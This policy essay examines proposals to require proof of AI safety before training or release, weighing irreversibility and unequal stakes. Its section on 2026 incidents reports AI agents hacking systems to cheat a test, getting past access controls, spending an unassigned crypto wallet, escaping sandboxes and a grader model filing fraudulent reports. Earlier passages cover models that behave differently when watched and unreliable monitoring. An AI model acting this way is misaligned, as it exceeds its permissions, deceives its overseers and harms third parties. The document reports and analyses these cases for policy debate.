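# Irreversible Harm and Unequal Stakes as a Defense of Requiring Proof of AI Safety Before Release

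## The demand for proof of safety and the charge that it is a ban

Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would forbid companies to build or release frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time, until the companies have shown that the models are safe. They apply above all to superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Critics object that nobody can prove such systems safe today, so the rule amounts to a ban. One reply from supporters is that development might stop, and that this would be the right result, because a mistake with such a system could be catastrophic and nobody could undo it.

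People inside the AI industry, as well as its opponents, have made versions of this demand. *Certified Safe* (2024) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the US Senate that the company supported licensing with risk assessments before deployment, and that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley wrote licensing into a bipartisan framework. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that they named neither the first limit nor anyone to enforce it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders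 wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, which would go further than any of these proposals.

### Affirmative safety

In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) developed the demand into a method of risk management. They define affirmative safety as a proactive case by the developer that its activities keep certain risks below acceptable levels. The regulator names the categories of risk and sets a threshold for each. The developer must provide the evidence, and an absence of clear signs of danger is not enough. They cite Richard Feynman's point about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger that a known fault could still cause a disaster on the next flight even though it had not caused one before.

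The example thresholds from Wasil and colleagues are strict. They are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for AI systems that escape human control, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock that society has not prepared for. Wasil and colleagues offer these numbers only as illustrations and attach no period to them, so the total risk allowed could grow with each release. If 1 in 100,000 is the allowance for each model, a hundred models would be allowed a combined risk of about 1 in 1,000. The nuclear rule they cite as a pattern instead sets a rate, requiring reactor designers to show an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years.

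Wasil and colleagues sort the technical evidence by its source. Behavioral evidence comes from a model's outputs, for instance from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous answers. Cognitive evidence comes from the model's internals. They propose testing whether a developer's tools can distinguish between two models that behave identically on a set of inputs, one because it follows its developer's instructions and the other because it follows them whenever it infers that somebody is watching. A harder version uses a hundred models, an unknown number of them deceptive. Developmental evidence comes from the training process, ideally as a mathematical proof that a design stays within certain bounds. In addition to the technical evidence, they consider the developer's practices: how well it guards the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could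 copy), its safety culture, and its capacity to respond to an emergency.

They acknowledged that little of this existed in 2024. Models were highly vulnerable to adversarial attack and could sometimes recognize a test. Work on reading a model's internals had not yet produced a finding that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety, and there were few formal guarantees for frontier models. Behavioral tests alone could not support a threshold this strict. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, 95 percent confidence that failures occur less than once in 100,000 trials requires about 300,000 trials without a failure, and that is on the generous reading that the threshold applies to one use of a model rather than its whole period of use. Running 300,000 prompts is easy, but the trials have to resemble the situations that matter, and nobody knows how to stage a convincing opportunity to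 escape human control for a model that can recognize a test.

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), which Miotti and Wasil first released in 2023 ahead of the UK's AI Safety Summit, proposes an earlier and harsher version. It has two tiers, both based on the computing power used in training. Above a "danger threshold", companies could develop a system only if they convinced a regulator, with affirmative evidence, that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low. Above a higher "moratorium threshold", only a single international consortium could develop one. The paper proposed starting the moratorium at 10^24 arithmetic operations, which Miotti puts at around the size of ChatGPT. The upper tier is therefore an outright ban for companies, and it would have begun near the level of products already on sale. Only the lower tier is a conditional prohibition, which forbids an activity until someone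 meets a stated condition.

Miotti lists what a company might have to show to meet that condition: that it understands how its system reaches conclusions, that it can stop the model from ever producing certain content, that the model cannot deceive people on its own initiative, and that breaking its safeguards would cost more than, say, $100,000. Miotti then concedes that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety", which gives critics a strong argument against the condition. Miotti calls this lack of knowledge concerning and infers that companies may have to look for new methods, but does not discuss softening the demand.

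Later evidence supports the admission. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Pachocki reported progress, including a newest model that was significantly better aligned than its predecessor. But OpenAI's main monitoring method, reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, was becoming less reliable, and the field had no satisfactory theory of how a model's training carries over to new situations.

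Developers do write safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines in the standard way as structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The existing ones claim much less than critics and supporters of the rule have in mind. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), there seems to be no safety case claiming that a model can do no harm in any setting because it is aligned. On that paper's reading, Google DeepMind's case that one model is unable to do harm depends on oversight around the model, which a customer who acquires the model does not get. "Nobody can show it" is thus true of that broad claim, which would matter most for superintelligence, but less clearly true of modest claims about present models under supervision.

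### The Statement on Superintelligence

The demand reached a much wider public on October 22, 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, released its Statement on Superintelligence. In its one operative sentence, the signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would stay in place until there is "strong public buy-in" and a broad consensus among scientists that developers will build it safely and keep it under control (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The signatories include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two founders of modern AI research, along with Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The institute later counted almost 65,000 names.

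This rule is looser than affirmative safety and in some ways harder to meet. It replaces a threshold and a regulator with broad scientific consensus, but doesn't define how many scientists that takes. It also requires public buy-in, which is not evidence of safety, so a developer could satisfy every scientist and still fail. The definition of superintelligence varies too. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reproduces the paragraph that introduces the sentence, which defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks"; the institute's announcement has "most cognitive tasks". Several generations of models might meet the second definition but not the first.

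In November 2025 Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the institute, defended the Statement in a podcast debate against Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Shapira hosted the debate and published the transcript as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Ball was then at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and has since joined OpenAI (Richmond, *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI*, June 2026).

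### Who must show what, and when

One of Tegmark's comparisons was with restaurants, which cannot open until somebody has checked the kitchen. The example also helps to separate the burden of proof from the standard of proof, which people tend to confuse. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle the question. When the inspector is unsure, the restaurant stays shut if the owner has to show that the kitchen is clean, but opens if the city has to show that it is dirty. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be for the side with the burden to win. The inspector might accept a working refrigerator and a look at the drains, or might require a laboratory culture from every surface. The owner carries the same burden in both cases, but opens next week under the lenient standard and perhaps never under the severe one.

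Miotti complains that many of the voluntary policies AI companies adopted in 2023 require proof of danger rather than proof of safety. Under a "responsible scaling policy", a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and carries on until a test finds one. An inconclusive test therefore lets the company proceed, whereas under affirmative safety it would have to stop. Tests as weak as the ones Wasil and colleagues describe will often be inconclusive, so the choice of who carries the burden of proof will decide many cases in advance.

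Whether the rule is a ban in practice, however, depends on the standard, and supporters do not all want the same one. Thezvi, who signed the Statement, doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe and thinks the aim is an acceptably low risk, as with most other things. How low the risk should be depends on how unequal the possible losses are, and this relation can be stated exactly using decision theory.

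Premarket proof is evidence of safety that a regulator must accept before a model is released or, in stricter versions, before it is trained. The familiar form is a license to release a product, but *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) points out that this may come too late because someone can steal or leak a model before its developer releases it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a gradual route to requiring proof before training. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit a safety case for each, and in time might need approval. If regulators could not be assured that the risk was low enough, the run would not go ahead.

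The events of 2026 added a second reason, that a model can be dangerous while it is still inside the lab. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capability. It had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Landymore reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. These delays were voluntary and measured in weeks, so they are poor evidence of how a rule that might hold for years would work.

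A check before training protects best against theft and accidents in the lab, but it also makes the burden of proof heavier because evidence is scarcest at that point. With no model to test, the developer has to argue from smaller models, forecasts of capability, and plans for security and evaluation.

### The ban charge

The strongest form of the ban charge is that nobody can tell developers how to meet the requirement. Industries can meet high standards when somebody can tell them what to do, but Ball argued in the debate that nobody can do this for frontier AI. The US aviation regulator, as he described it, asks a manufacturer for positive statements that an inspector can check, such as that the metal in a turbine has a certain chemistry and conforms to a certain technical standard. It does not ask for proof that the plane will never crash. For a system as general as a frontier model,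 nobody has a list of checkable statements that together establish "this will not escape control", so the developer is left to prove a negative.

Ball added that the rule is circular. Researchers cannot find out by speculation whether superintelligence is safe, he argued; they have to build it, or at least large parts of it, and study it in a constrained setting. A prohibition on development, if the authorities take it literally, forbids the very work that could meet the condition for lifting it. This seems to have been what bothered him most. In an exchange that thezvi reproduces, Ball wrote that he would have kept silent about a statement that superintelligence should never exist, and that the "until proven safe" part was what concerned him, since he could not see how existing research would proceed under it. (Thezvi doubts that he would have kept silent.)

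An exemption for research would resolve the circularity, but if only an approved group may do the work, that group has a monopoly, perhaps a worldwide one run by governments. Ball regards such a monopoly as a danger in itself, and the consortium in Miotti's plan would hold exactly this kind of monopoly.

Ball is also concerned about who would judge whether a model is safe. He said he would not worry much about the outcome if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, though he would not support such a law. But he expects a real licensing body to include people with other interests at stake, who might vote down a beneficial model because it threatened jobs. If he is right on all these points, nobody knows how to meet the condition, and some of the people judging whether a developer has met it would have reasons to say no regardless. The prohibition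 would then have no foreseeable end, and its supporters ought to defend it as a ban.

Supporters reject the label "ban". In a comment that Hardin includes, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement of adequate safety measures. In the debate, Tegmark described a law that would list outcomes society will not accept, such as the overthrow of the US government, without mentioning superintelligence. Companies would have to make a quantitative case that their product would not cause those outcomes. Ball observed that this was a licensing regime rather than the Statement's prohibition, which seems right. The circularity objection is also much weaker against a rule that applies only at release, because the lab may then build the system and study it first. If the rule applies before training, the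 objection remains nearly as strong, unless work on smaller systems can supply the missing evidence.

### The irreversibility reply

Supporters could meet the ban charge by lowering the standard, or by moving the check from training to release. Those who give the irreversibility reply do neither. They can accept that no developer is able to show safety today, and they deny that this counts against the rule. Their argument has four steps:

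1. Advanced AI could cause some harms that nobody could undo.
2. Wrongly allowing such a system loses far more than wrongly blocking it.
3. So the developer must show safety first.
4. If no developer can, that is a reason to wait and not to lower the bar.

All four appear in what Tegmark said to Ball, though not together. He said losing control of superintelligence would be "game over", whereas some people would survive even a nuclear war. Societies learned to regulate fire and cars from accidents, rightly in his view, but with hydrogen bombs "one mistake was one too many", and he thinks the same is true of superintelligence. He also thinks blocking it would sacrifice little, because AI tools that people can control would still bring cures and productivity, and superintelligence in twenty years would be better than in three if the delay made it safe. He holds that companies must demonstrate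 safety, and that the regulator should tell a company that cannot make its case, "Come back when you can."

Someone could accept some of these steps and reject others. The second requires an estimate of both errors, and blocking a technology can also do permanent harm. People die of diseases that a delayed system would have helped to cure, and if Ball is right about monopolies, the institution that does the blocking could become a tyranny that nobody can remove. The third step assigns the burden of proof but does not set the standard, so it is compatible with quite a lenient rule. The answer to the ban charge depends mostly on the fourth step. A person who accepts the first three could still argue that waiting is pointless if researchers learn about safety mainly by building, or that the bar was too high from the start.

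Ball did not reject all four. He agreed that lawsuits after the fact are a poor remedy for the worst cases: if someone used a company's model to start a pandemic that did a hundred trillion dollars of damage, the victims could bankrupt the company and still go mostly uncompensated. For risks like that, he said, it makes sense to have public policy that does not wait for the harm. He disagreed with Tegmark about whether extinction is one of those risks, because he had seen no persuasive account of how it would happen. They also disagreed about what a system of prior approval would cost. Ball argued that anyone who proposes a new top-down regime also bears a burden of proof, to show that the regime is worth its cost, and that nobody had yet shown this for AI.

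## Which harms are irreversible, and whether advanced AI could cause them

Ball and Tegmark's disagreement about extinction concerns the first step of the irreversibility reply, that advanced AI could cause some harms nobody could undo. This step combines two claims, that some harms are irreversible and that an AI system could cause one. The first claim is less simple than it looks, because people use "irreversible" in at least four senses, and a harm can fit one without fitting the others. Much of the careful work on the word comes from environmental law and philosophy, because environmental treaties and statutes have relied on it for decades.

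### Four senses of "irreversible"

In the plainest sense, an irreversible harm is a permanent one, meaning that no one could restore what was there before, at any price. Death and the extinction of a species are the standard examples.

Much of the harm people call irreversible could be undone, but at too great a cost. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that even a lost forest can be restored if somebody pays for it. On this view, reversible and irreversible harms lie on a continuum, and it is more useful to ask how much a reversal would cost. Whether a harm counts as irreversible also depends on the period considered. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, reviewed 91 scientific articles that relied on the idea and found that three quarters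 never defined the word. Some used it for a permanent loss, such as an extinction, and others for a change that would outlast some period people care about. Two influential articles on climate tipping points distinguished a "political" horizon of less than a century from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years.

A loss can also be irreversible because nothing can replace what was lost. No payment would make up for the loss of a species of tiger, for example, and people who object to it do not think of it as losing a large sum of money. Sunstein, who takes this idea from environmental ethics, adds that irreplaceable things are not infinitely valuable, since people will give up a great deal, but not everything, to protect a child or a friendship. A decade later, *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein 2018) extended the idea to losses that people can only partly remedy, and noted that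 outsiders may never know whether the remedy was enough.

For AI, the most important kind of irreversible harm is losing the ability to correct later mistakes. A government that lets loggers clear an ancient redwood forest can't choose to keep it after learning more. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open option value. An AI harm could also remove the people or institutions that would make the choice. A city's people can rebuild after a great fire and rewrite the fire code, but a regime that had abolished courts, elections and a free press would have removed the usual means of restoring them.

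In the irreversibility reply, a harm is irreversible if people cannot undo it without sacrificing more than they could bear, or if it removes the means of undoing it. Irreplaceable losses are usually irreversible too, but irreplaceability is mainly a reason to think a loss is serious.

### Why permanence alone proves little

Everything is irreversible in a trivial sense, because time runs in one direction. Sunstein gives the example of a man who plays tennis instead of working and can't get the afternoon back. He observes that a five-year delay in drilling for oil in Alaska is also irreversible. The same reasoning applies to a five-year delay in AI. If irreversibility were enough reason to forbid an act, it would often be enough reason to forbid not acting as well.

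So the change has to be large and for the worse. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but it doesn't call for a special principle. Sunstein suggests that on this reading irreversibility amplifies the seriousness of a harm, and he compares it to a rule in American courts. Someone who asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops an activity before the trial, must show that the harm would be irreparable, but a minor irreparable harm does not suffice. Sunstein's earlier paper *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) sets out two separate principles. The first is that regulators should pay for the option of preventing an irreversible harm later, and the second is that they should take special precautions against the worst case when it would be catastrophic. The irreversibility reply depends on harms that fall under both principles.

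Some arguments about AI rest on an unstated assumption that permanent changes are serious. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of irreversibility, and asks whether each purely describes a change or partly evaluates it. "Nobody can recall a published model" is a description. It is true even of a small, obsolete model that could not hurt anyone, so it becomes a reason to forbid publication only when combined with a claim about how bad the consequences would be. It is also a mistake to assume that serious harms are permanent, since a financial crash can cost trillions of dollars and economies still recover.

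### When it becomes too late

Each harm has a point of no return, after which no one can prevent it, and this point can come long before anyone suffers. A regulator who checks a model at release can prevent only harms that have not yet passed that point. Four cases that people often raise differ a good deal in when it comes.

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible because anyone can download them and run the model, and nobody can collect every copy. A company that only rents out access can still shut the model off. A check just before release is early enough to prevent publication but too late to prevent theft, which can happen as soon as training has produced weights worth stealing. Permanent copies do not necessarily cause irreversible harm, since defenders can still repair vulnerable software and watch for misuse, and if the model is weak they don't need to do anything.

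Deaths in an AI-assisted pandemic would be permanent, but the harm would become irreversible only late in the chain of events. Someone has to get help from the model, obtain materials, make the pathogen and release it, and other people can intervene until it spreads. Ball relied on this in the debate that Shapira hosted, saying that "bits" are very hard to regulate but that the physical world has chokepoints, such as high-security laboratories and the companies that make DNA and other nucleic acids to order. He had worked on policies for screening such orders for pathogens in the Trump administration. A check on the model at release is useful against this harm, but other safeguards remain after it. The check matters more if the developer plans to publish the weights, because the developer can then no longer withdraw the model's help.

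Loss of control means that people can no longer stop or correct an AI system that acts against their wishes. If it lasted, it would be irreversible by definition. Tegmark argues that it could last if machines became better than people at every job, including research, mining and building robot factories, because they could then make more of themselves and would no longer need people. On this account, control is lost for good once the machines can maintain themselves against human opposition. The decisive step might come much earlier, for instance when a system copies itself out of a lab, and it need not coincide with a product launch. Bengio and Stix (2025), in *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*, argue that the internal and often private development of AI is a serious threat to society. If the decisive step could happen during internal use, the check has to come before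 internal use, and even that would be too late if the step could happen during training.

Ball himself fears tyranny. He described a state in which a small group controls some tool of violence, a middle class with legal protections lives off rents, and a large underclass has very little practical agency. Past tyrannies have usually ended, so this harm might be irreversible only on the political horizon that Buhr and colleagues describe, unless AI removes the ways tyrannies end. A ruler depends on the obedience of human police, soldiers and censors, but might depend on nobody if machines did their work. A group could use a model for this purpose without releasing it, so a release check would not catch this use. Ball thought licensing and several other kinds of regulation would make tyranny substantially more likely.

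Early checks also help because decisions become harder to reverse once people have acted on them. Sunstein discusses a case under the US National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study a project's effects before committing to it. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, reasoned that an agency that decides first and studies afterwards has already caused harm that a court may be unable to repair, because officials are reluctant to tear down what they have built. A developer that has just paid for a very large training run would be similarly reluctant to delete the resulting model, and a regulator would be reluctant to order its deletion.

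### Whether people can still learn from mistakes

Tegmark's contrast between cars and hydrogen bombs depends on his claim that technology has grown steadily more powerful and that, above some level of power, learning from accidents becomes a bad strategy. He puts most AI below that threshold, including self-driving cars and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. In his view, the usual system of lawsuits and repairs can continue for these technologies.

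Trial and error requires somebody to survive the failure, work out what caused it and change the next attempt, which helps explain why there should be a threshold. Suppose that each new system has a 1 percent chance of failing disastrously. If people can recover, they learn from each failure and may get the chance down to 0.1 percent for later systems. If they cannot recover, the first failure comes too late to teach them anything they can use. The chance of getting through 100 such systems is then 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent, and nobody learns from the successes what the failure would have looked like. People can improve those odds only by learning from less than a disaster, such as smaller failures in weaker systems.

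Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, do not think that will be enough. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that researchers can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, but the methods have to work the first time they are used on a system that is strong enough. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that an AI that tries to escape from a lab today can seem "kind of cute" because it is not close to succeeding. Much smarter systems with the same strange drives, he said, would rearrange the world for their own purposes, and people would die as a side effect.

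Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, reaches a similar conclusion while claiming to know less. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) writes that people cannot expect to settle several of the most basic disputes about AI's future and safety until it is too late to change course. In an interview that Reed summarized, Irving considered the companies' plans for aligning their models plausible. But all the evidence for those plans comes from models that are still below human level in important respects. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first attempt to fail, while Irving's position requires only that nobody can tell beforehand whether it will, which is much easier to defend.

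Ball thinks people who imagine AI disasters treat AI as a meteor hitting a static society, when society is a complex system that adapts. He said that someone who had seen the AI tools of 2025 five years earlier would have predicted the end of elections and of software engineering as a job, and neither had happened. He would therefore let rules emerge in the traditional order, in which people build a technology, gain experience with it, take the injuries it causes to court, and gradually turn what they learn into standards and then into law. He argued that when experts write the standards first, they tend to produce unrealistic and burdensome ones. He expected the traditional process to take a decade or more, and when Tegmark asked, he agreed that superintelligence might arrive before then.

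That answer is a serious concession unless even superintelligence would take effect slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that it would. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting organizations to change how they work. They think the last takes decades, especially where errors are dangerous. If they are right, powerful AI will spread gradually through institutions, and many of its failures will appear while they are still small enough to correct. They recommend that governments invest in resilience, the capacity to absorb damage and repair it, rather than restrict who may build AI.

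Slow adoption protects well against harms that depend on adoption. A hospital that does not yet trust a model with its patients will not suffer from the model's errors. Slow adoption protects much less against an AI agent that breaks into other people's computers, because the agent can harm owners who have not adopted AI themselves.

The pace of development also matters. Ball observed that people have long used iron to make better iron and computers to make better computers, and that no such loop has ever run out of control. Tegmark agreed about the past but thought this was because people had always been part of the loop and had slowed it down. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, driven mainly by its growing ability to build its own successors. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave this as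 a reason to slow down. His report weakens the part of Ball's case that relies on having a decade to spare. Another part of Ball's case has held up fairly well. He had predicted that by roughly 2030 a system would have largely solved mathematics without posing the risks that worry Tegmark. By September 2026, as Smith (2026) noted in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, AI had already solved one of the most important open problems in mathematics, and no AI takeover had occurred.

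### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. Amodei writes that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that scored their performance. Nobody was harmed, and the economic damage was minimal.

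OpenAI then opened a web page for disclosing such cases. By October 16 it listed 19, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most dated from May or June, but OpenAI had not discovered or disclosed them until months later. In one case, a government website blocked a model, which found a way past the access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Its written reasoning included several doubts about whether this was ethical, but it continued. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it, reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned", and used them for a payment that its task required. In the most recent case, from October 6, a model assigned to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

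The page did not cover everything promptly, either. OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki forum, and the incident became public through Reuters, not OpenAI (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*).

OpenAI paused model training twice. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the first pause came after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers run a model, and that the company was moving resources to safety. OpenAI announced the second pause on September 25, after an agent on a search task got around its network restrictions on September 20 and reached a public chatbot. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, cites OpenAI's statement that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received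 it 3 minutes later. OpenAI rated this escape less severe than the earlier ones, but still decided not to restart the training run, whose reward system already penalized such escapes. It decided instead to begin a new run with more alignment measures. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that the company would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards. It was also holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent and had not quite met the company's standard.

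Anthropic disclosed three similar cases after reviewing more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, 北京商报 reported. Its models had left the sandbox and reached real systems because an outside testing partner's network isolation was faulty. The two affected companies had not noticed until Anthropic told them.

One can read all this as successful trial and error. The failures came while the damage was small, and the developers changed their practices. According to Forlini, OpenAI now blocks models from the live internet during training and evaluation and monitors all of that activity for misalignment. It detected the September problem in minutes, whereas it had taken months to find some of the June ones. Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because studying the alignment of the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.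 He calls the current models an almost endless gold mine of insight. If he is right, researchers can learn more from systems below the threshold than Yudkowsky and Soares allow.

The same record fits the pessimistic view about equally well. Weak systems would probably fail in recoverable ways first whether or not a final disaster lies ahead, so 19 recoverable failures do little to settle the matter. The absence of an unrecoverable failure does not settle it either, since, as Tegmark remarked about extinction, nobody would be there to discuss it. Amodei does not find the small damage reassuring. He thinks that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have been catastrophic, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That harm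 would be very serious, but people could probably still recover from it, so the forecast supports the claim about severity more than the claim about irreversibility.

A failure stays recoverable only if people notice it and respond before the system does something they cannot undo. Eighteen minutes was fast enough for an agent that had contacted a chatbot, but it would be much too slow for a system that could copy itself to other machines in five minutes. Failures by weaker agents give little idea of how long a stronger one would need. The response can also fail. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch did not work in the September case. On the day OpenAI announced that pause, it also reported that in simulations one hijacked agent could spread malicious instructions to others like a computer worm, though it had seen no real-world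 effects.

The incidents are more informative about two narrower questions. One is whether companies would notice a dangerous model in time. Ball suspected that any major lab would call the authorities rather than release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. Tegmark answered that the makers of thalidomide, a medicine that caused severe birth defects, would not have sold it either if they had known. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra supports Ball. But OpenAI did not learn of three of the June cases until August or September, which supports Tegmark. This seems to me the stronger evidence, because a company won't hold back a model over a danger it doesn't know about.

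The other question is when developers should have to prove safety. A rule that applied only at release would have come too late in the hospital, wallet, grader and September cases, because those models were all in training, in testing or in use inside the company.

### How likely people think it is

Published estimates of the probability of a disaster differ by a factor of about 9,000, partly because they cover different events. Ball and Tegmark gave their estimates in the debate. Smith reports two more, one from Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger and one from Grace and colleagues' survey of thousands of AI researchers.

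| Source and date | Event | Condition or period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, November 2025 | AI systems take control of the world and kill large numbers of people | No further regulation | About 0.01% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2024 | Human extinction or a similarly bad outcome | Varied with the wording of the question | Median 5–10%, mean 15–20% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade | Over 10% |
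| Irving, October 2026 | Everyone dies because of the development of smarter-than-human AI | Depends on what people do in the next 2 to 10 years | About 50% |
| Tegmark, November 2025 | People lose control of superintelligence | No system of prior approval | Over 90% |

Tegmark's event, a loss of control, is the broadest of these. People might survive it, so any one forecaster should give it a higher probability than extinction by the same route. Tegmark's figure also assumes that governments do nothing, and he told Ball he was quite optimistic that they would act. He based the figure in part on a calculation he had made with three MIT students about recursive scalable oversight, in which weaker AI systems help people supervise stronger ones in a series of steps. In their most optimistic scenario, he said, control failed 92 percent of the time. That result applies to one method of control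 under a model's assumptions, and it becomes a forecast only if nobody finds a better method.

Ball's 0.01 percent estimate covers a much narrower event, in which AI takes over and also kills large numbers of people. This excludes the tyranny he fears most and thinks far more plausible. If a lasting tyranny counts as irreversible harm, his estimate of irreversible harm from AI in general would have to be a good deal higher. He also gave the figure before the incidents of 2026.

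None of these numbers is based on past cases, because there are none. Irving claims no precision for his 50 percent, which he says reflects how many basic questions are still open. The survey's mean is well above its median, so a minority of researchers must have given very high answers. A regulator could not responsibly pick one figure from the table and treat it as the risk.

Even the lowest figure, Ball's 0.01 percent, is high by the standards of some supporters of affirmative safety. It equals 1 in 10,000, ten times the 1 in 100,000 that Wasil and colleagues offered as an example threshold for AI systems that escape human control. The comparison is rough, since Ball's estimate covers the technology's whole future and their threshold has no stated period. Ball also said that nobody who is intellectually honest can put the chance at zero, so he does not reject the first step of the reply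 outright. He thinks the chance is too small to justify what Tegmark proposes.

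## How unequal losses set the standard of proof

Ball thinks a 0.01 percent chance of catastrophe is too small to justify requiring prior approval. Whether he is right depends on how much people would lose from wrongly allowing an AI system compared with wrongly blocking one. The irreversibility reply infers from unequal losses that the developer should bear the burden of proof, and simple decision theory supports part of that inference.

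### The threshold

Suppose a regulator has to allow or block a system. If the system is safe, allowing it brings a benefit B. If it is not, allowing it causes a catastrophe with a loss L. Let p be the probability of catastrophe, and count blocking the system as zero. The expected value of allowing it is then

(1 − p)B − pL

and allowing it is better than blocking it only if this is above zero, which works out to

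p < B / (B + L).

The limit depends only on the ratio of L to B. If L is 1,000 times B, the limit is 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1 percent, and a risk of 0.01 percent is well below it. If L is 100,000 times B, the limit is about 0.001 percent, and the same risk is ten times too high. Two people who both accept Ball's 0.01 percent could therefore still disagree about whether to allow the system.

The calculation also works backward, from a proposed threshold to the ratio it implies. The 1 in 100,000 that Wasil and colleagues suggest for loss of control makes sense if the catastrophe would be about 100,000 times as bad as going without the benefit. Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, suggests a stricter threshold in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). Price notes that airlines have about one serious accident per 10 million flights and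 offers this rate as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species, which implies a ratio of about 10 million. But the figure comes from the airlines' safety record rather than an estimate of L and B, so an industry with a worse record would have given a looser bound.

B is only what people lose by blocking the system. If they could safely have the same system five years later, B is the value of having it five years sooner, which is much less than the system's whole value. People disagree a good deal about how much those five years are worth. Irreversibility enters the formula by making L larger, because a loss that nobody can repair keeps harming people long after they would have recovered from an ordinary disaster.

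### How the cost of an error changes the evidence needed

Long before the debate about AI, Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that the evidence needed to accept a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. Evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner would want high confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but less confidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the scientists of the Manhattan Project had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously faced the question in this form.

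Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgments by just reporting a probability and leaving the decision to officials. A scientist who reports a probability, he reasoned, has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability has this value, and so has judged the evidence for it to be good enough. If he is right, a lab's safety team can't give the regulator a risk estimate free of value judgments, because the team has to decide how much checking the estimate needs, and that depends on what would happen if it were wrong.

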